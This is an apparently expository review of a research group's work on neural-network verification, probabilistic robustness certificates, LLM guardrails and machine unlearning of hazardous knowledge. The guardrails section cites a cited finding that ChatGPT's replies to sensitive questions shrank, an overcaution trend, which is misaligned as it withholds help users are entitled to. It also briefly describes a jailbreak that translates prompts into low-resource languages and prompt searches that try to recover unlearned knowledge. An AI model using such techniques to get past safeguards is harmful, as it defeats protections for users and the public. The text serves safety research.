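The field's annual competition is the best evidence of what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 tools on standard problems and reported the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

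A solution rate of 94% sounds as if the problem were nearly solved, but many of the problems are easy. A deliberately simple entry, which tries one standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 of them. The harder material shows where the limits are:

- The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change.
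- The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their problems allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.
- Even networks trained to be easy to verify cause trouble. In 60,000 checks on six of them, α,β-CROWN ran out of time in 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On the worst network it was 14%.

Easily verified networks also tend to be less accurate. One of the six classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of them that changes of up to 2/255 per pixel would not alter the correct answer. For a network built to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

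Computing resources also limit verification. Standard bound propagation needs all the weights and intermediate formulas to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) verified similar inputs together, which was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying them one by one. Gains of this size help, but they don't change how quickly the computing requirements grow.

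Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. For most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

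None of the 13 tools uses DeepGO's method. The most similar is SobolBox, which came twelfth. It also treats the network as a black box and searches for its highest and lowest outputs. When SobolBox claims that a property holds, its developer calls the claim "high-confidence but unsound". The same description would fit DeepGO when it estimates *K*.

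## Robustness guarantees and language-model safety: the group's research since 2019

Since DeepGO, Ruan's group has also worked on guarantees that come from running a model thousands of times on randomly altered inputs. The method works on networks of almost any size and requires no access to their weights. The guarantee can take two different forms, depending on how one uses the samples.

### PRoA: how often a random change causes a mistake

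A camera on a bumpy road produces rotated and blurred pictures, which differ from the original by far more than a slight change to each pixel. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022), led by Tianle Zhang with Ruan as corresponding author, measures **probabilistic robustness** to changes of this kind. A network passes on a given picture if the chance that a randomly drawn change produces the wrong label is below a threshold τ, set at 5% in the paper.

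PRoA picks a random setting, such as an angle between −35 and 35 degrees, alters the picture accordingly and runs the network on it. It counts the result as stable if every label's confidence has changed by less than half the original gap between the top two labels. If those two labels had confidences of 0.90 and 0.06, each change must be smaller than 0.42. Changes that small can't put another label above the original top one, even if the top label's confidence falls while the other's rises.

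The share of stable results among *n* samples, *m*, is an estimate of the true share μ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

ε = √{[0.6 ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / *n*}.

PRoA certifies the picture once *m* − ε is at least 1 − τ, rejects it once *m* + ε is below 1 − τ, and otherwise keeps sampling. Standard bounds require *n* to be fixed in advance, because checking after every sample and stopping at the first good result makes that result more likely to be wrong. The first term in the formula accounts for the repeated checks.

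Suppose a network correctly classifies a handwritten 7, with steady confidence, at every angle from −35 to 34.3 degrees, but classifies it as a 1 from there to 35 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, it fails on 0.7 degrees out of 70, or 1% of the time. After about 6,000 samples with about 60 failures, *m* is 0.99 and, for δ = 0.0001, ε is 0.04. PRoA therefore certifies the picture. The same network fails a worst-case test, because a rotation of 34.5 degrees changes its answer.

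Zhang and colleagues tried PRoA on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. These are the results for an ordinarily trained network, at 99.99% confidence per photograph:

| Change | Correct at every setting tried | PRoA certificate | Correct at random settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation, up to 35 degrees | 26.9% | 32.0% | 76.8% |
| Resizing, up to 30% | 45.4% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
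| Shifting, up to 30% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Blur | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.1% |

The weaker standard makes a large difference for resizing, where many photographs failed at some setting but rarely at one chosen at random. It makes little difference for rotation, which suggests that most photographs that failed did so over a wide range of angles.

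PRoA is also stricter than its own definition requires, since a label can stay the same despite a big drop in confidence. For one network trained to resist attacks, PRoA certified only 12.9% of the photographs, although 16.7% kept the right label at every angle tried and so ought to have passed.

On four full-size networks and 500 photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, PRoA took an average of 4 to 71 seconds per photograph, depending on the network and the change made to the image. Under rotation, it certified one of the networks, ResNetV2-50, on 57.8% of the photographs. The paper describes these as the photographs with more than a 5% chance of failure, which appears to be a mistake, because certified accuracy counts the photographs that pass.

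### Certificates from noise

**Randomised smoothing** also relies on sampling, but it covers the worst case. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the version that Ruan's group uses. It was designed for classifiers, and it replaces the network with a smoothed model that outputs the class the network predicts most often over many copies of the input with random noise added.

Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer has a probability of at least *p*₁ and no other answer has more than *p*₂, the smoothed model keeps its answer for every change of size up to

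*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *R* is 0.128. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.025. The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies but leaves it mostly overlapping the old one, so the change can't overturn a clear majority.

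Estimates from sampling can be wrong here too, so the certificate holds only with high confidence. When it holds, it covers every change within *R*, including one chosen by an attacker. It applies to the smoothed model, not to the original network.

Ronghui Mu led the work that extended smoothing to teams, again with Ruan as corresponding author. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, studies agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An attacker can alter what each agent observes. At every step, the method samples 10,000 noisy versions of the observations, and each agent takes the action it chose most often. The formula gives each agent its own radius, and the team's radius is the smallest among the certified agents.

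The chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of agents. If each agent's certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance for four agents is up to 4% at each step. Mu and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false certificates. They first multiply each agent's *p*-value, a measure of statistical evidence, by a factor for how much that agent's action matters to the team.

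An agent can also change its action without affecting the team's reward, so they bound the reward separately. Where the samples do not clearly favour one action, a search follows both the most common action and the second most common. The bound is the lowest total reward on any branch.

In Switch, a small game with four agents, one team had a guaranteed reward of at least 14.0 for changes up to 0.036. An actual attack of that size reduced the team's reward to 14.4, so the bound was nearly as high as it could be. With less noise the gap was wider, with a bound of 14.4 and a reward of 19.4 under attack. In Checkers, with two agents, the bound and the reward under attack were identical in every test. A team with a certificate can still play badly. A second Switch team, trained by a different method, had a guaranteed reward of −20 and earned exactly that under attack.

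The guarantee looks weaker than the paper suggests, for two reasons. First, multiplying a *p*-value by a small factor makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, and the algorithm as described does not require the factors to average one, the usual condition for weighting tests this way. Second, the tree search only checks that the two most common actions together keep a majority. After an attack, those two could have 26% each while a third action had 48%. The agent would then take the third action, on a branch the search never followed.

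### Accepting a small chance of failure

Zhang and colleagues defend the weaker, probabilistic guarantee by citing engineering practice. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, allows for some risk remaining after every precaution, and wireless networks are useful although they occasionally lose messages. When a bumpy road tilts a camera, nobody is choosing the worst angle, so the important measure is how often the network fails. A worst-case test also can't distinguish the network in the example, which fails at 1% of angles, from one that fails at half of them.

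The argument fails if an attacker is looking for the bad angle, because once they find the 34.5-degree rotation, they can use it every time. In a real case, the driving system BEVDet withstood random disturbances but not those found by a deliberate search.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. If the camera were mounted at 34.5 degrees, the same network would constantly fail on that picture. Zhang and colleagues call the 5% tolerance widely accepted in practice, but it is generous. For a camera taking 30 pictures a second, it would permit an average of 1.5 wrong answers a second.

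PRoA's bound requires many more samples when the tolerance is stricter. For a network that never fails, a 5% tolerance takes about 3,800 samples, and a 0.1% tolerance takes about 10 million. Most of those 10 million samples are needed because of PRoA's particular bound. A test that fixed its sample size in advance and allowed no failures would need only about 9,200 samples for a 0.1% tolerance.

The weaker guarantee is therefore a reasonable measure of reliability when the disturbances are accidental and someone has measured how often they occur, but it is a poor measure of security. The group has continued to work on this kind of guarantee. Ruan's dblp entry includes *ProTIP*, a 2024 paper led by Yi Zhang that applies probabilistic verification to text-to-image models, and *PRBench* followed in November 2025.

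### From the textbook to language models

*Machine Learning Safety*, the 2023 textbook by Huang and colleagues, covers this material for students and practitioners. Its 17 chapters fall into four parts: safety properties, threats, solutions and extended solutions. It teaches readers to find a model's weaknesses, reduce them during training and apply formal verification.

A month after the book came out, the group published its first broad treatment of language models. Other people led all the language-model papers described here. Ruan co-authored them, but the positions they take are not evidence of his personal views on regulation or catastrophic risk.

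Xiaowei Huang led *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), with Ruan as second of 17 authors. They asked how far "verification and validation" could be extended to such models. In engineering, this means checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs, so it includes testing as well as proof.

They saw two main obstacles. Methods that analyse a network's weights become impractical when there are billions of them, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time, while most existing tools assume a fixed output. They recommended black-box methods and cited DeepGO and its successors as examples. They conceded that the existing black-box verifiers for text, which can show, for instance, that swapping in a synonym won't change a classification, did not scale to large language models. They knew of no research on verifying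 such models.

Their more immediately practical suggestions included working on smaller, compressed models and monitoring a model while it runs. A monitor could, for example, pass the code a model writes to a compiler or program verifier, and its mathematics to a theorem prover. They doubted that training alone would make such monitors unnecessary in the foreseeable future, because models learn from incomplete data.

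The survey's section on regulation describes the 2023 debate over a six-month pause in AI development without taking a side. The survey argues that technical methods are necessary but may not be enough, and that the field urgently needs to write industrial standards with the workable measures that regulations lack. For safety-critical uses, it recommends mathematical evidence, such as statistical guarantees, in addition to benchmark scores.

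Some people in AI safety expect less from proofs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supported formal verification as part of a portfolio but said many papers substantially over-claim. The survey's call for statistical guarantees is less open to this criticism than a call for full proofs would be.

### Guardrails

A **guardrail** is a component that checks or filters a language model's inputs or outputs. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as a filter applied after the model produces its text. Either way, engineers can build and test it separately from the model.

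Yi Dong and Ronghui Mu jointly led the group's position paper on the subject, which appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Ruan was eighth of nine authors. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, examined three open-source products:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, is itself a language model, which sorts questions and answers into categories that the user defines.
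- Nvidia's NeMo compares a question with stored examples and follows the rules attached to the closest ones.
- Guardrails AI checks an answer against a written specification and asks the model to try again if it fails.

Dong and colleagues argue that these products provide basic parts but no method for building a satisfactory guardrail from them. They want developers to follow the process used for safety-critical software, from specification through design and testing to release.

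Requirements are hard to specify because they conflict. A filter that blocks words such as "guns" would be useless to people working in crime prevention. To show that caution also has drawbacks, the paper cites a study in which ChatGPT's replies to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. Dong and colleagues propose having specialists from several disciplines settle the requirements for each use, then combining trained components for common cases with explicit rules for rare ones.

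Their testing proposal comes directly from the group's earlier research. A defence that stops known attacks often fails against new ones, so they want to score guardrails by certified robustness, using either statistical bounds, such as randomised smoothing, or deterministic ones. They also cite a scale of assurance from 0 to 10, on which ordinary attacks are at level 1 and sampling methods with optimisation or statistical guarantees, including Ruan's 2018 work, are between 7 and 9. DeepGO seems to deserve that rating only when its Lipschitz constant is proven.

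*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a mathematical limit on what any such process can achieve. If a model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide which is which. For some clear policies, no such algorithm exists. An example would be a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files, since no algorithm can predict this for all programs. A guard that blocked every forbidden program would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones.

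The theorem rules out a perfect guardrail, but it does not show how often a real one will fail. Dong and colleagues never promised perfection, and they recommend guardrails for specific, well-defined situations. A more practical difficulty is that a robustness certificate needs a stated set of changes to the input. For images, a limit on the change to each pixel is a natural choice. Attackers who target language models, however, often rewrite the whole question. Dong and colleagues cite an attack that got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating English prompts into languages with little training data. A certificate for a few replaced words would not cover such a translation, and it is unclear what limit would.

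### Removing knowledge from the model

**Machine unlearning** changes the model itself so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge. Jinwei Hu led the group's paper on this, *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with Ruan as fourth of seven authors. Citing the position paper by Dong and colleagues, *FALCON* says that guardrails require a lot of computation and are often inadequate against attacks. It argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is safer because it has none to reveal.

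The difficulty is to remove this knowledge without damaging the rest. FALCON uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and works in three steps:

1. It finds the layer where the model's internal values for the two collections have the least in common, as measured by mutual information. It then changes only that layer.
2. It trains the layer so that the values for the unwanted text move away from their original pattern, towards a new direction that avoids the main existing ones. The values for the other text must stay close to the original.
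3. It resolves conflicts between these two aims. If the forgetting update *f* opposes the retaining update *r*, FALCON replaces *f* with *f* − (*f*·*r*/‖*r*‖²)*r*, which removes the opposing part. For *f* = (−1, 1) and *r* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1).

Hu and colleagues measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores about 25%. They measured damage to general knowledge with another test, MMLU. RMU was the strongest competing method overall.

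| Model | Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 34.5% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | FALCON | 26.7% | 25.3% | 57.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Original | 65.4% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | RMU | 50.8% | 33.5% | 59.6% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | FALCON | 27.7% | 25.3% | 60.3% |

FALCON brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance and lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues set up every method to preserve general ability, so RMU might forget more if it were allowed to lose more of that ability. When they replaced the training objective in step 2 with a simpler one, the Yi model's hazardous-knowledge score went back up to 50.7%. Without step 3, the model forgot just as much but lost about two more points of general knowledge.

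Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the lost knowledge with an automated search for prompts. The search ran for up to 2,000 rounds, and the biology score never rose above 28.9%. This is good evidence that the removal withstands that attack, though not that it withstands others. The obvious next test is further training on the removed material. They warn in their introduction that attackers can reintroduce unwanted information this way, but they do not test it in their main experiments.

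The models were also small, with six or seven billion parameters, and handled only text. Dong was still presenting the method at Liverpool in January 2026, in a seminar series on verification. Two preprints from March 2025, both led by Xiangyu Yin with Ruan as last author, cover models that take images as well as text. CeTAD is about a certified measure of toxicity, and TAIJI is a defence against images designed to bypass a model's safeguards.
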